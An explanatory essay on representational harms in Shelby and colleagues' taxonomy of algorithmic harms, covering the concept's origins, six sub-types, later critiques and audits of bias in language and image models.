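# Representational harms in Renee Shelby's taxonomy of sociotechnical harms

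## The six sub-types and how Shelby's team arrived at them

Representational harm occurs when a computer system depicts or classifies social groups in ways that reproduce unjust hierarchies between them. Examples include photo software that labels Black people "gorillas" and an image search for "CEO" that returns a page of white men in suits. Most early research on fairness in machine learning dealt with a different kind of harm, such as the loss of a job or a loan. The term "representational harm" dates from 2017 and is now the first category in a taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems by Renee Shelby, a researcher at Google and at the Australian National University's JusTech Lab, and ten co-authors, most of them also at Google.

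Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and sorted the harms they found there into five categories. They released a first version in October 2022 and the final one in 2023, and they reworded some definitions in between. The categories are:

- Representational harms, in which beliefs about social groups, and unjust hierarchies between those groups, turn up in a system's inputs and outputs.
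- Allocative harms, in which a system unfairly withholds opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans or housing.
- Quality-of-service harms, in which a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. Speech recognition that mishears Black speakers more often than white speakers is a standard case.
- Interpersonal harms, in which technology damages relations between people or a person's sense of self, for instance through stalking, harassment or loss of privacy.
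- Social system harms, in which the damage falls on a whole society, as with disinformation or pollution.

### Where the category comes from

The distinction between allocative and representational harm predates the taxonomy. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew it in *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 paper for a conference on the history of computing. Crawford explained why in a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast. The four had reviewed the computer science papers on bias and found that these dealt with economic harm, in which a system counted as biased if it denied someone a job, bail or credit. That research left out systems that demeaned a whole community without making decisions about anyone.

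The idea reached a much larger audience in December 2017, when Crawford gave a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias" at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the largest machine learning conference. Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience* put attendance at nearly 8,000. Crawford proposed looking at harm instead of bias, partly because "bias" has more than one meaning. Statisticians use it for a systematic error of estimation and lawyers for prejudgment, so a system can be unbiased in the statistical sense and still produce a result that is biased in the legal sense.

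She defined an allocative harm as one that occurs when a system allocates or withholds an opportunity or resource. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* quotes her as saying that representational harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of ...", whether or not anyone is denied a resource. Shelby and colleagues define their first category in nearly the same words.

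Crawford also contrasted the two harms. According to detailed notes on her talk from Packt Hub, a technology publisher's blog, she described allocation as immediate and easy to count, happening in a discrete transaction at a particular moment. She said representation affects attitudes and beliefs over the long term, and is cultural, diffuse, and hard to formalise or track. A copy of her slide in *Bias I*, a set of notes on a personal website, has the same contrasts.

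She went further and claimed that representational harm lies at the root of allocative harm. Packt Hub's notes include the claim, and *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) says she applied it to *all* allocative harm. She illustrated it with a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up ads hinting at a criminal record. An employer who sees such an ad when looking up an applicant may pass that applicant over. The example shows one plausible way a depiction can affect a decision, but it isn't enough to support a claim about all allocative harm.

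*The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) makes a weaker version of Crawford's claim, that representational harms *often* lie at the root of allocative ones. An example from the same work suggests why the weaker version is safer. A grading system may mark down strong pupils in poor communities because its formula relies on their school's average. This is an allocative harm, but the formula doesn't depict the pupils to anybody. A low opinion of poor schools may have influenced the choice of formula, but that is a claim about the people who chose it, and it would need evidence in each case. Shelby and colleagues still keep some of Crawford's claim in their framework, which describes allocative harms as a matter of how representations shape a model's decisions.

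Other researchers soon took up the distinction. Harini Suresh and John Guttag, for example, used it in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) to describe the consequences of faults at each stage of building a machine learning system.

Crawford divided representational harms into five types, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives as stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, recognition and ex-nomination. Recognition concerns failures to see someone, such as when Nikon camera software took Asian faces to be blinking. Ex-nomination means leaving the dominant group unnamed, as the norm, while labelling everyone else, as in "female politician". Much of Shelby's later list already appears in Crawford's. Denigration became demeaning, under-representation went into erasing, and failures of recognition were split between erasing and quality-of-service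 harms.

### The review

Shelby and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps how a field uses its concepts, to learn how computing researchers conceptualise harm. Between February and July 2022 they searched the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large research index, for eight phrases, including "algorithmic harm", "allocative harm" and "representational harm". The search returned 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They found another 125 items by following citations, searching the output of NGOs and professional bodies, and drawing on their own contacts. They excluded 38 that did not meet their criteria or had no full text available, which left 172.

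Two researchers independently recorded how each text defined or framed harm. The team then grouped these descriptions into codes, merging near-duplicates such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". When several terms described the same idea, they chose the most cited one, provided it was broad enough to cover the rest. They did this clustering three times. They also consulted product managers, software engineers, user-experience researchers, and a group of ethicists and social scientists, some of whom tried the taxonomy out on real or imagined projects. They kept the number of categories small because they intended the taxonomy for practitioners who knew little about harms.

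The team reports strong agreement in the literature on what representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm mean. Some of that agreement probably comes from how the team searched. Searching for the phrase "representational harm" will mostly turn up authors who took the phrase and its definition from the same few sources. The team found more than half of the initial material in other ways, which reduces this problem, but following citations also tends to lead back to those sources.

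The coding produced 14 codes for representational harm. The team mapped these onto six types that Jared Katzman and colleagues had set out in a 2021 workshop paper on image tagging, the task of attaching descriptive words to pictures. Barocas and Wallach, two of the four people behind the original distinction, were among Katzman's co-authors. The six sub-types therefore began as an analysis of one kind of system. The review gives reason to think that harms from other kinds of system fit under them too, but it is much weaker evidence that coding the literature without Katzman's types would have produced six sub-types.

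Image tagging was a sensible place to begin. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a later revision of the list, Katzman's team point out that computer vision systems seldom allocate opportunities or resources, so they harm groups mainly through how they depict them. The list has not always had six types. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), Wang, Barocas and colleagues credit Katzman's team with five, leaving out alienation.

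### The sub-types

In the October 2022 version, stereotyping occurs when a system conveys an oversimplified understanding of a group that reinforces an undesirable social hierarchy. One example is a language model that refers to "women doctors" as though "doctor" by itself meant a man. Shelby and colleagues also mention an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of Black women. A study of gender alone or race alone could easily miss this pattern.

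For the 2023 version, the team adopted a definition from social psychology by James Hilton and William von Hippel, who treat stereotypes as beliefs about the characteristics and behaviour of a group's members and about why those characteristics go together. The earlier wording tied stereotypes to social rank, whereas this definition also covers flattering and trivial ones. Whether an output expressing such a stereotype counts as a harm then depends on the definition of the parent category, which requires that the system reinforce a group's subordination.

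A system demeans a social group when it reinforces a representation of that group as having lower social status. The 2023 version borrows fuller wording from Wang and colleagues, who add that the group appears less deserving of respect. The sub-type draws on sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea of controlling images, which are the pictures, phrases and stories that people use to keep a group subordinate. Software that confuses Black people with animals is an example, because people have long used that comparison to keep Black people subordinate.

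Sweeney's study of online ads is the main example. She found that searches for Black-identifying first names returned a greater percentage of ads with the word "arrest" in their text than searches for white-identifying ones. Shelby and colleagues describe these as ads for bail bond businesses, while Gizmodo describes them as ads for criminal background checks. The harm appears only when someone compares the ads for the two sets of names. This fits an entry in the 2022 version's table of specific harms, where the team counts qualitative differences in how a system represents groups as a form of demeaning. Crawford, however, had used the same study in her keynote to talk about *stereotypes* of Black criminality. Both descriptions seem right, and two careful coders could well put the same output under different sub-types.

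Erasing occurs when people, attributes or artifacts associated with a social group are systematically absent. Shelby and colleagues say that stereotypes reflect patterns of over- and under-representation, with erasure as the extreme. In their example, a woman planning her wedding to another woman searched for "lesbian wedding" and kept seeing straight ones. Her words, like those of the other users in the team's table, come from earlier research with users. The table of specific harms also lists under erasing the ideas and social relations that a system treats as the norm, which widens the sub-type considerably. These norms are harder to find than an absence in a set of search results, since they may lie in the options a designer never thought to offer.

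Alienating is the least intuitive of the six. It occurs when a system's output does not acknowledge someone's membership in a social group and the person feels disconnected or isolated as a result. Katzman's team thought it especially likely where a system fails to recognise injustices that a group has suffered, so the table of specific harms includes descriptions of socially significant events that ignore injustice. A caption that called a civil rights march a "street parade" would be an example. Shelby and colleagues instead quote a participant in a study of image search, who said that a lack of representation "further promotes the idea that you don't belong". This participant is describing the effect of an erasure. The definition also depends on how the person feels, so nobody could establish the harm from the output alone.

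A system denies people the opportunity to self-identify when it classifies their membership in a group without their knowledge or consent. The example is a person who was frustrated that classifiers got "integral parts" of their identity wrong and recognised only two genders. The definition does not require an error, however. Even a correct classification takes away the person's choice of whether, when and to whom to disclose their identity, so better accuracy would not remove the harm. Shelby and colleagues add that the consequences can be material, since such classification aids surveillance and has contributed to wrongful arrests.

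Reifying essentialist social categories means treating a socially made category as natural and fixed. A system does this when it sorts people in a way that makes the criteria for belonging seem natural, typically by inferring gender, race or sexual orientation from a person's appearance. In the team's example, the harm starts in the design, before anyone has used the system. The example comes from a technical description of automatic gender recognition. The method compares faces with a template to capture differences in shape between male and female faces, on the assumption that these differences change with "the face gender".

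This last sub-type is easy to confuse with the denial of self-identification because one gender classifier will often do both. Consent would remove only the denial of self-identification. If everyone in a photograph agreed to have software infer their gender from the shape of their jaw, nobody would have lost the chance to self-identify, but the software would still present gender as a property of the jaw.

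### Overlaps and limits

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge grey areas within and between their five categories, and their own lists contain several. Alienation, for example, is a sub-type of both representational harm and quality-of-service harm. Under quality of service, it covers the frustration, disappointment or anger people feel when a technology fails them because of who they are. The two kinds can in principle occur separately, since a system can work perfectly and still fail to acknowledge somebody, but when a camera cannot detect a person's face, the same failure causes both.

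The team discusses misgendering in three places. The first is under erasing, and the second is under self-identification, where their clearest case is a classifier that assigns a non-binary person to a gender they do not belong to. They also list it by name among the emotional harms in the interpersonal category. Cultural harms, a sub-type of social system harms, include the systemic erasure of culturally significant objects and practices, although the definition of erasing already covers artifacts associated with a group. The example of cultural harm, an image search for "thug" that showed mostly Black men, would equally fit the team's definitions of stereotyping or demeaning.

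These overlaps seem less of a defect if some of the categories are read as stages of one process. The team set out to cover effects on individuals, communities and society at large, and one search result can have all three. It depicts a group, hurts a person who sees it and, along with millions of others like it, shifts what a culture takes for granted. The alienating sub-type fits this reading badly because its definition combines the depiction with the hurt it causes. The categories also shouldn't be added up, because a single misclassified face could count under three or four of them. Shelby's team warns against using the taxonomy to quantify the overall degree of harm that a system may pose.

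Shelby's team does not regard the list as final. The team also acknowledges that its corpus consists mainly of academic work and reports published in English, and that Western perspectives dominate it, which shapes which experiences count as harm at all. People who live with a harm may describe it in terms that scholars do not use, and some harms may be missing from scholarship entirely.

Shelby's team also offers no guidance on how to identify, evaluate or control a harm. They left this out deliberately, reasoning that practitioners work from different positions and have their own assessment procedures, which the taxonomy can supplement. The gap may be tolerable for allocative harm, because a bank can count refused mortgages by group and argue about the threshold afterwards. With demeaning or alienating outputs, an assessor must first decide what to count, which comparison would be fair,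 and whose judgment of an image or a sentence should be final.

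## Conceptual analysis: whether the definitions hold up

Katzman's team kept revising the list that Shelby's team had borrowed. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, the final paper by Katzman's team on image tagging, has only four types: reifying, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing. It leaves out two of Shelby's six sub-types, alienating people and denying them the opportunity to self-identify, although Katzman's team had first proposed both.

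### From six types to four

Katzman's team merged alienation into erasure. They now use "erasure" when a system's output doesn't reflect that people's membership in a group matters to what a picture shows. Their example is a photograph of women suffragists marching, which a system tags "people", "walking" and "street". The tags are all correct, but they leave out the injustice that the women were marching against.

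Katzman's team dropped the denial of self-identification from the list for a different reason. They hold that a representational harm damages the standing of a whole group and so affects all its members, whereas an imposed label wrongs a particular person. They call this an individual harm that can cause all four harms still on the list. A system that infers gender from appearance reifies gender. If it applies the tag "women" accurately to white women but not to Black women, it demeans Black women, and if it has no tag for non-binary people, it erases them.

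The definition of alienation holds up less well. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, the final version of their taxonomy, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) support it with an early draft by Katzman's team and one image-search user's remark about not belonging. They report that no other work in their corpus of 172 texts described alienation as a type of representational harm. Keeping the label could still be useful in practice. Someone checking for erasure will probably look for things that are missing, and the suffragist tags leave out nothing visible, so a separate entry for alienation might prompt them to consider a harm they would otherwise overlook.

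The case for keeping self-identification is stronger. Shelby's team ground it in autonomy, and even a single loss of autonomy can harm a person without changing their group's standing. Katzman's team agree that this is a harm but dispute how to classify it. Shelby's own definition of representational harm gives them some support, because it requires a system to reinforce the subordination of a group. The interpersonal category seems to fit better, since it already covers damage to a person's sense of self. But if the harm is moved there, someone reviewing a face classifier for bad depictions may miss it because they don't check the interpersonal category.

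### What the word "harm" refers to

The revision grew out of earlier criticism of the word "bias". In a 2020 survey of language-processing research, Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Hanna Wallach found that people measuring the fairness of language systems often didn't make clear why what they measured was bad. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in image captioning, where an earlier team had shown that captions differ with the skin tone of the person pictured but had not specified what harm the differences might do. Drawing on Blodgett's survey, Katzman's team addressed the problem by asking how an output helps to reproduce a social hierarchy.

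"Harm" has a similar problem. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, object that writers on AI sometimes use the word for what a system does, sometimes for the effect of what it does, and sometimes for wider consequences of building or deploying the system. They cite Shelby's taxonomy as one of seven examples. The objection seems fair, because the taxonomy lists stereotyping, which is something a system does, alongside alienation, which is at least partly something a person feels.

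Unclear definitions make representational harm harder to measure. One evaluator may count offensive outputs while another surveys users, and both may report a rate of "representational harm". *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems built on large language models. They described being unable to use many of the publicly available measurement instruments, such as benchmarks and metrics. Some instruments did not meaningfully measure what these practitioners wanted to measure. Clearer definitions would help with that problem, but not with the practical and institutional barriers the interviewees also described.

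Corvi's team take their remedy from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Their running example is a diner who asks, "Can you pass the salt?" The *locutionary act* is the words in their order. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does by uttering them, in this case making a request. The *illocutionary effect* is the immediate linguistic consequence, that the hearer has now been asked for something. A *perlocutionary effect* is whatever happens in the world as a result. The words alone don't determine whether the hearer passes the salt, passes the pepper or throws the salt.

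Corvi's team apply the same steps to text from a language model. The text is the locution. Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are illocutionary acts, so they belong to the system's behaviour. The representational harm is a perlocutionary effect, namely that the output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. To explain illocutionary acts, Corvi's team rely on how a human reader interprets the words. Austin's successors often relied on the speaker's intention, which doesn't work for software.

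They then define the three acts by the comparisons that each one draws:

- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats the trait in question as a mark of being a genuine member. "Women are terrible at math" does all of this, since it implies that a woman who is good at maths is somehow less typical of women. The trait can also be flattering or neutral.
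- **Demeaning** disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, without making the trait a test of genuine membership. A mild case is a remark that some group is "so brave in the face of so much adversity", which reduces people to one admirable quality.
- **Erasure** disempowers a group by making a social hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is. Asking whether two distinct groups aren't "basically the same" is an example.

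Under these headings, Corvi's team list about three dozen narrower patterns, such as treating adults like children or denying that a group exists. The boundaries between the headings are still unclear. The remark about bravery appears in their table under demeaning, but in a footnote they class such praise, including sentimental stories about inspiring disabled people, as stereotyping. They accept that one sentence can both demean and stereotype.

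The definitions change what an evaluator would count. FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses with human annotations, counts "Sally is terrible at math" as a weaker form of stereotyping. Corvi's team disagree, because the sentence doesn't connect Sally's maths to her being a woman, or even establish that she is one. This is sensible for a single sentence. But if a system repeatedly wrote that Sally was bad at maths and John was good at it, the pattern would be hard to excuse, even though no single sentence would count as stereotyping. The online ads Sweeney studied, Shelby's main example of demeaning, raise the same difficulty. Corvi's team acknowledge that they look at particular outputs instead of distributions, and that their framework would need some adapting for other approaches.

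Their scheme also rearranges the rest of Shelby's list:

| Sub-type in Shelby's taxonomy | *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* | Corvi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Type of representational harm | Act |
| Demeaning | Type of representational harm | Act |
| Erasing | Type of representational harm | Act |
| Alienating | Absorbed into erasing | Pattern of erasing; if it means a feeling, a real-world effect |
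| Denying self-identification | Individual harm that can cause the four types | Immediate linguistic consequence of describing someone as a group member |
| Reifying | Type of representational harm | Immediate linguistic consequence of the three acts |

The two revisions agree about alienation but disagree about reifying and self-identification. Katzman's team think that imposing an identity on someone can lead to stereotyping, demeaning or erasure. Corvi's team think this order is backwards, because the person loses the chance to self-identify as a result of the system's earlier output about them.

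### Whether changed beliefs are the harm

In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) surveyed existing definitions, including Shelby's, and called most of them "behaviorist" because they refer to observable conduct, such as derogatory language or discrimination, and largely leave out mental states. Chien and Danks instead define a representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that may in turn damage that person. They treat behaviour only as a symptom from which an observer might infer the change.

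In one of their examples, an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk, but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost no resource, but may wrongly come to think less of themselves. In another, a user asks ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars and gets Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and other men. A girl who plays might conclude that a professional career is unlikely for her, another reader might start to see soccer as a men's sport, and a third might not be harmed at all.

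Chien and Danks also argue that a negative association is not always wrong. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy accurately, and the description could help a government widen access to credit. If developers removed the association, some people might get loans without the support they need to repay them.

Corvi and colleagues reply that the two lists complement each other, because Chien and Danks catalogue perlocutionary effects while Corvi's team catalogues the acts that cause them. This distinction helps sort the lists, but the two teams would still disagree about a stereotyping output that changes nobody's mind. Corvi's team would count it as a harm, because they hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched the moment a system produces the output, whereas Chien and Danks would look for a change in someone's thoughts or feelings.

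Chien and Danks have the stronger argument here. An effect should be something that could fail to happen. If entrenchment follows automatically from the output, nobody can observe it separately, and the distinction Corvi's team drew between behaviour and effect becomes unclear again.

Chien and Danks's own definition, however, is hard to apply. Psychologists already have questionnaires for distress, social anxiety and perceived competence, but an evaluator would need answers from before and after a conversation, and perhaps years of follow-up. The evaluator would then have to show that the conversation, rather than something else in the person's life, caused any change. Chien and Danks admit that constant surveys would annoy users and skew the results. They expect evaluators to use behaviour instead in many cases, though only as a clue to what people think.

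Chien and Danks's definition also drops the requirement that a harm reinforce an unjust hierarchy, which has an odd result. If a chatbot stops depicting computer scientists as uniformly male, some men may become less likely to picture themselves in the job, and Chien and Danks have to discuss this as a possible harm to men. They answer that men were never entitled to the advantage, so removing it may be permissible. Shelby's definition doesn't need this argument, because more varied depictions don't subordinate men. It seems best to keep her requirement and treat effects on beliefs as a separate question that experiments can answer.

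### Erasure as a comparison

Erasure is a particularly difficult case because the evidence for it is often an absence. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing) that existing definitions are either too broad to apply or too closely tied to one kind of system. They propose a six-part definition for an evaluator to fill in. They define erasure as a *de-emphasis* of a *target* in an *object of analysis* that ought to reflect some *base knowledge*. The evaluator judges it against an *alternative* that does less to reproduce a set of undesirable *background conditions*.

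They illustrate this with a system that summarises news articles. Given a report of a police shooting, it writes that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The six parts work out as follows:

1. The target is whatever the system may have erased, in this case the officers' role in the killing.
2. The object of analysis is the place where the evaluator looks for the erasure, which is the summary.
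3. The background conditions are social or historical patterns that a system ought not to repeat. Critics of the news media have described a habit of playing down police officers' use of deadly force.
4. The base knowledge is the information that the output should reflect. For a summary this is the original article, so if the article never said who fired, the summary could hardly be at fault for leaving it out.
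5. The alternative is a better output, such as "police officers shot and killed him".
6. The de-emphasis is the difference between the two versions. The first puts officers at the scene but obscures the fact that they did the shooting.

Shelby and colleagues would struggle to classify this case as erasure. They treat erasure as extreme under-representation, a systematic pattern that a single summary can't show. The officers also appear in the summary, and they aren't the people its wording harms. Liu and colleagues allow for all of this. They think one output can sometimes be enough for erasure, and they separate the target of an erasure from its victims. For example, a history that leaves out the colonial states harms Indigenous communities, not those states.

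Liu's team also fill a gap in Shelby's account. To call a group under-represented, an evaluator needs some idea of how much representation would be right. Liu's team reviewed nine language-processing papers on erasure and found that they rarely stated this. One study measured "geographic erasure" by checking how readily a model completed "I am from" with a given country, then comparing the result with that country's share of the world's English speakers. Liu's team ask why the standard should be that share rather than, say, the country's share of the model's users.

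Some erasures are visible only across many results. A full page of straight couples in the results for "lesbian wedding" is much stronger evidence of erasure than a single one, and Liu's team accept that such cases require a count. Their definition is more useful than Shelby's whether an erasure appears in one result or only across many, because it requires the evaluator to state the comparison. The evaluator's choices can still be disputed. Someone who rejects the criticism of police reporting could fill in the same six parts and find no erasure, but both sides would know that they disagreed about part three.

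### The taxonomy applied to disability

Much of this criticism comes from a small group of researchers. Wallach helped write the original 2017 paper and both Katzman's and Corvi's revisions, and Blodgett worked on Katzman's paper and Liu's. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, all at the University of Maryland, provide a useful test from outside this group. In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (2024), they used Shelby's categories to sort the harms to disabled people that they found in 75 publications, most of them from computing venues between 2019 and 2023. They identified about 175 instances of harm and grouped them into 48 patterns.

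The Maryland team found all of Shelby's sub-categories except environmental harm. They found alienation, for which Shelby's team had found little support, and the denial of self-identification. They also needed three new categories. Two concern quality of service. A blind user, for instance, may have no way to check whether a system's output is correct, and an institution may rush to adopt cheap assistive technology that undermines the support people already have. The third is the uncritical use of the medical model of disability, which locates the problem in a person's body rather than in society. The team classed this as cultural harm, although it is close to what Shelby's team call reifying.

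The Maryland team did not need to add to the six representational sub-types. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because researchers who start with a list of categories and read generously will usually find something to put in each. The publications seldom named a category of harm, so the team mostly assigned the labels by interpretation. One researcher did the annotating, and the team chose not to seek agreement because they regarded conflicting readings as informative.

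The team found that the stigma attached to disability shapes how systems depict disabled people. In one case, a chatbot gave stereotyped descriptions of disability that distressed readers. The team labelled this as stereotyping, and also as erasing because the descriptions implied that non-physical disabilities did not exist. They recorded the case as two instances of harm, so their totals depend partly on how readily an annotator divides one output into several harms.

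## Audits: what language and image systems produce

An audit feeds a system chosen inputs and counts or codes the outputs. To measure a sub-type of representational harm this way, an auditor has to decide what to count and what to compare the count with, and the choice of comparison often determines whether the audit finds harm.

Whether an audit finds that a group is under-represented can depend on the standard used for comparison. Suppose an auditor asks an image generator for 100 pictures of "a doctor" and 10 of them show women. Women are under-represented compared with either an equal split or a workforce in which 40% of doctors are women. If the developer then adjusts the system so that 45 of the 100 pictures show women, they are still under-represented compared with an equal split, but over-represented compared with the workforce.

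Neither the workforce share nor an equal split is a neutral standard. The workforce share suits a system that people use to show how things are, but a developer who adopts it will keep reproducing whatever kept women out of medicine. An equal split avoids that but misdescribes the profession.

Under-representation becomes erasure when a group all but disappears, but Shelby's definition doesn't give a threshold. If a system produced 100 pictures of medical professionals and none showed a woman, that would qualify whether an auditor pooled the pictures or checked each user's results separately. The two methods can give different results when women are rare but not absent. Suppose each picture independently has a one-in-ten chance of showing a woman. An auditor who pooled 100 pictures would find about ten women and report under-representation. But few people ask for 100 pictures, and if each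 user asked for ten, an auditor who checked their results separately would find that about 35% of users saw no women.

### Five kinds of measurement

Counting who appears is only one way to measure a harm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* sorts the computational approaches to fairness in image tagging into five:

- Incidence-based approaches look for tags, images or pairings that the auditor has already judged unacceptable, such as the tag "gorilla" on a picture of Black people.
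- Distribution-based approaches compare how often tags or types of image occur for different groups, as in the doctor example.
- Performance-based approaches compare a system's accuracy across groups.
- Perturbation-based approaches change one thing in a picture, for instance by adding a wig, and check whether the tags change.
- Internals-based approaches examine the model itself, for instance with a map of the regions in a picture that most influenced a tag.

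Katzman's team found that an auditor can use each of the five approaches to measure all four types of harm on their list. In the distribution-based approach, for example, gender tags that vary with hair length are evidence of reifying, and tagging men with professions more often than other people is stereotyping. Applying "beautiful" more often to white people is demeaning, and giving dishes from the Global North their proper names while tagging dishes from the Global South "food" is erasing. All four audits would compare frequencies, so nobody could tell from the method alone which harm an auditor meant to measure.

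If a gender classifier gets a perfect accuracy score, someone worried about unequal performance would see a success, while someone worried about reifying social categories would see a warning. Nobody can perfectly tell gender from a face, so the test's designers must have assumed that it was possible.

In *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) combined several harms in one "safety score", which they calculated for 24 older language models and 13 marginalised groups. They used 6,541 sentences about those groups, which human raters had marked from 1 (benign) to 5 (very harmful). For each sentence, they divided the model's *perplexity*, which is higher the less likely the model is to produce the sentence, by the harm rating. The safety score is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher result.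 A perfect model would score 1, but every model scored below 0.5 for every group.

Dividing perplexity by the harm rating explains a good part of that result. If a model assigns a perplexity of 20 to both a harmful sentence rated 4 and a benign one rated 1, the scaled values are 5 and 20, and the comparison counts against the model. In the averages that Hosseini and colleagues report, every family of models assigns a slightly lower likelihood to the harmful sentences than to the benign ones. Their definition also covers negative perceptions and stereotypes together, so a low score can't be used to tell whether a model demeans a group or stereotypes it.

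In their work on image captioning, Wang and colleagues instead used several measurements for each harm. They ran VinVL, a leading captioning system at the time, on 17,360 pictures from one standard dataset and 14,560 from another. To look for stereotyping, they counted captions containing a word that the picture didn't support, reasoning that a system may fill gaps with stereotypes. In the first dataset, 65% of captions contained such a word. The team stressed that this was an upper bound, and some of the "errors" were artefacts. For example, their dictionary treated "street" as a kind of "road", so a caption could count as too specific for saying "street".

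They counted 28 captions with demeaning words in the second dataset, but the count could range from 7 to 613 depending on how they handled words with several meanings. They also checked four insults that depend on context, such as calling women "girls" or Black men "boys". In the first dataset, 27 of the system's captions contained one, compared with 178 human-written captions. The system probably did better because its captions were blander. The dataset also has five human captions for each picture, which gave people more chances to offend. VinVL would seem full of stereotypes to someone who read only the 65% figure, but better than people to someone who read only this comparison.

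### A stereotype that came back

Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) report the best-known stereotyping result for language models in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts containing the word "Muslim" and found that it often continued them with violent text. When they swapped in the names of other religious groups, violent continuations became significantly less common. This is a perturbation-based test because only the group changed.

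*Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that about 65% of completions of prompts about Muslims were violent, based on a keyword count. Because a keyword count doesn't distinguish an attack on a mosque from an attack by a Muslim, the study separated out the cases in which the character in the prompt wasn't the perpetrator.

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, then tested whether OpenAI's later training had removed the association between Muslims and violence. In two replications, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned against biased and toxic output, produced few violent completions and showed only a weak bias. But when the team replaced the names of religions with common first names associated with them, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold. ChatGPT, the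 later product, showed a bias many times stronger regardless of how they phrased the prompt.

This skew shrank and then grew again. The experiment with names also suggests that the first improvement was partly specific to the test. None of these models is current, so the figures shouldn't be taken to describe the systems of 2026, but these results are a good reason to distrust any claim of progress based on one style of prompt.

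### Stories without identity words

Most audits of language models, like the one by Abid's team, name a group in the prompt, but the output can also be skewed when the prompt names none. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from five 2023 models, including ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2. Their 100 prompts asked for stories about Americans at school, at work or in relationships, and none mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Half were neutral, such as one about two romantic partners on a date. The other half involved a difference in power, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

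The team inferred race from first names. Since a name like Joy could belong to someone of any race, they divided each name among racial groups, using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had stated their race. Maria, for instance, counted as 72.3% Latina.

The neutral prompts tested for omission, which corresponds to erasing in Shelby's taxonomy. The measure was the ratio of a group's share of characters to its share of the US population. White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and the setting, and the median ratio for white names was between 1.25 and 1.34. The median ratio for Middle Eastern and North African names in stories about work was 0.22. Non-binary characters appeared at about a tenth of the census rate.

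The prompts about power tested for a harm closer to demeaning. In the school stories, Maria appeared 13,580 times as the struggling student and 364 times as the star. Sarah, a mostly white name, was the star 10,925 times and the struggling student 5,939 times. Ahmed was the struggling student 134 times and never the star. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, so John tutors her. The team read a sample of the stories for stereotypes and found that Latino, Asian and Middle Eastern characters often appeared as foreigners who needed help to adjust.

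The raw counts are better evidence than the study's most dramatic ratios, which come from dividing by a number close to zero. One such ratio has Claude 2.0 casting Latino boys as struggling students 1,308.6 times as often as stars. Another problem is that the prompts ask for "an *American* star student who mentors a struggling student", which could suggest that the second student isn't American. This might inflate the number of foreigners in the weaker role, but it wouldn't explain why so many of them were called Maria, or why Jamal, a mostly Black name, was a struggling student 211 times and a star 40 times.

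Newer work finds fewer insults and more clichés. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,512 synthetic personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with what real people wrote. Synthetic personas are invented self-descriptions that researchers sometimes use in place of survey respondents. The models emphasized racial markers far more than people did. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions, quotes "immigrant", "sanfrancisco" and "kimchi" as words that marked the Asian personas. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this pattern *algorithmic othering* and find both stereotyping and erasure in it. The tone is often positive, and a filter for toxic language would pass nearly all of this text.

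*Insidious by Design* (2026) found a similar pattern in South Africa. Researchers had four models continue stories about characters with South African names, and all four tended to place characters with Black African names in or near townships. The characters were sympathetic, and the researchers say the models are not obviously racist. But the Black characters' stories were about obstacles they had to overcome, while the white characters' stories were about their futures.

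These audits are hard to combine into a trend because they use different prompts, groups and baselines. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites an evaluation in which seemingly minor choices, such as how a prompt asks the model to adopt a role, substantially changed how much stereotyping appeared. The safest reading is that overt hostility has become a smaller part of what auditors find, while skews in who appears, and in what role, have persisted across several generations of models.

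### Places and people that go missing

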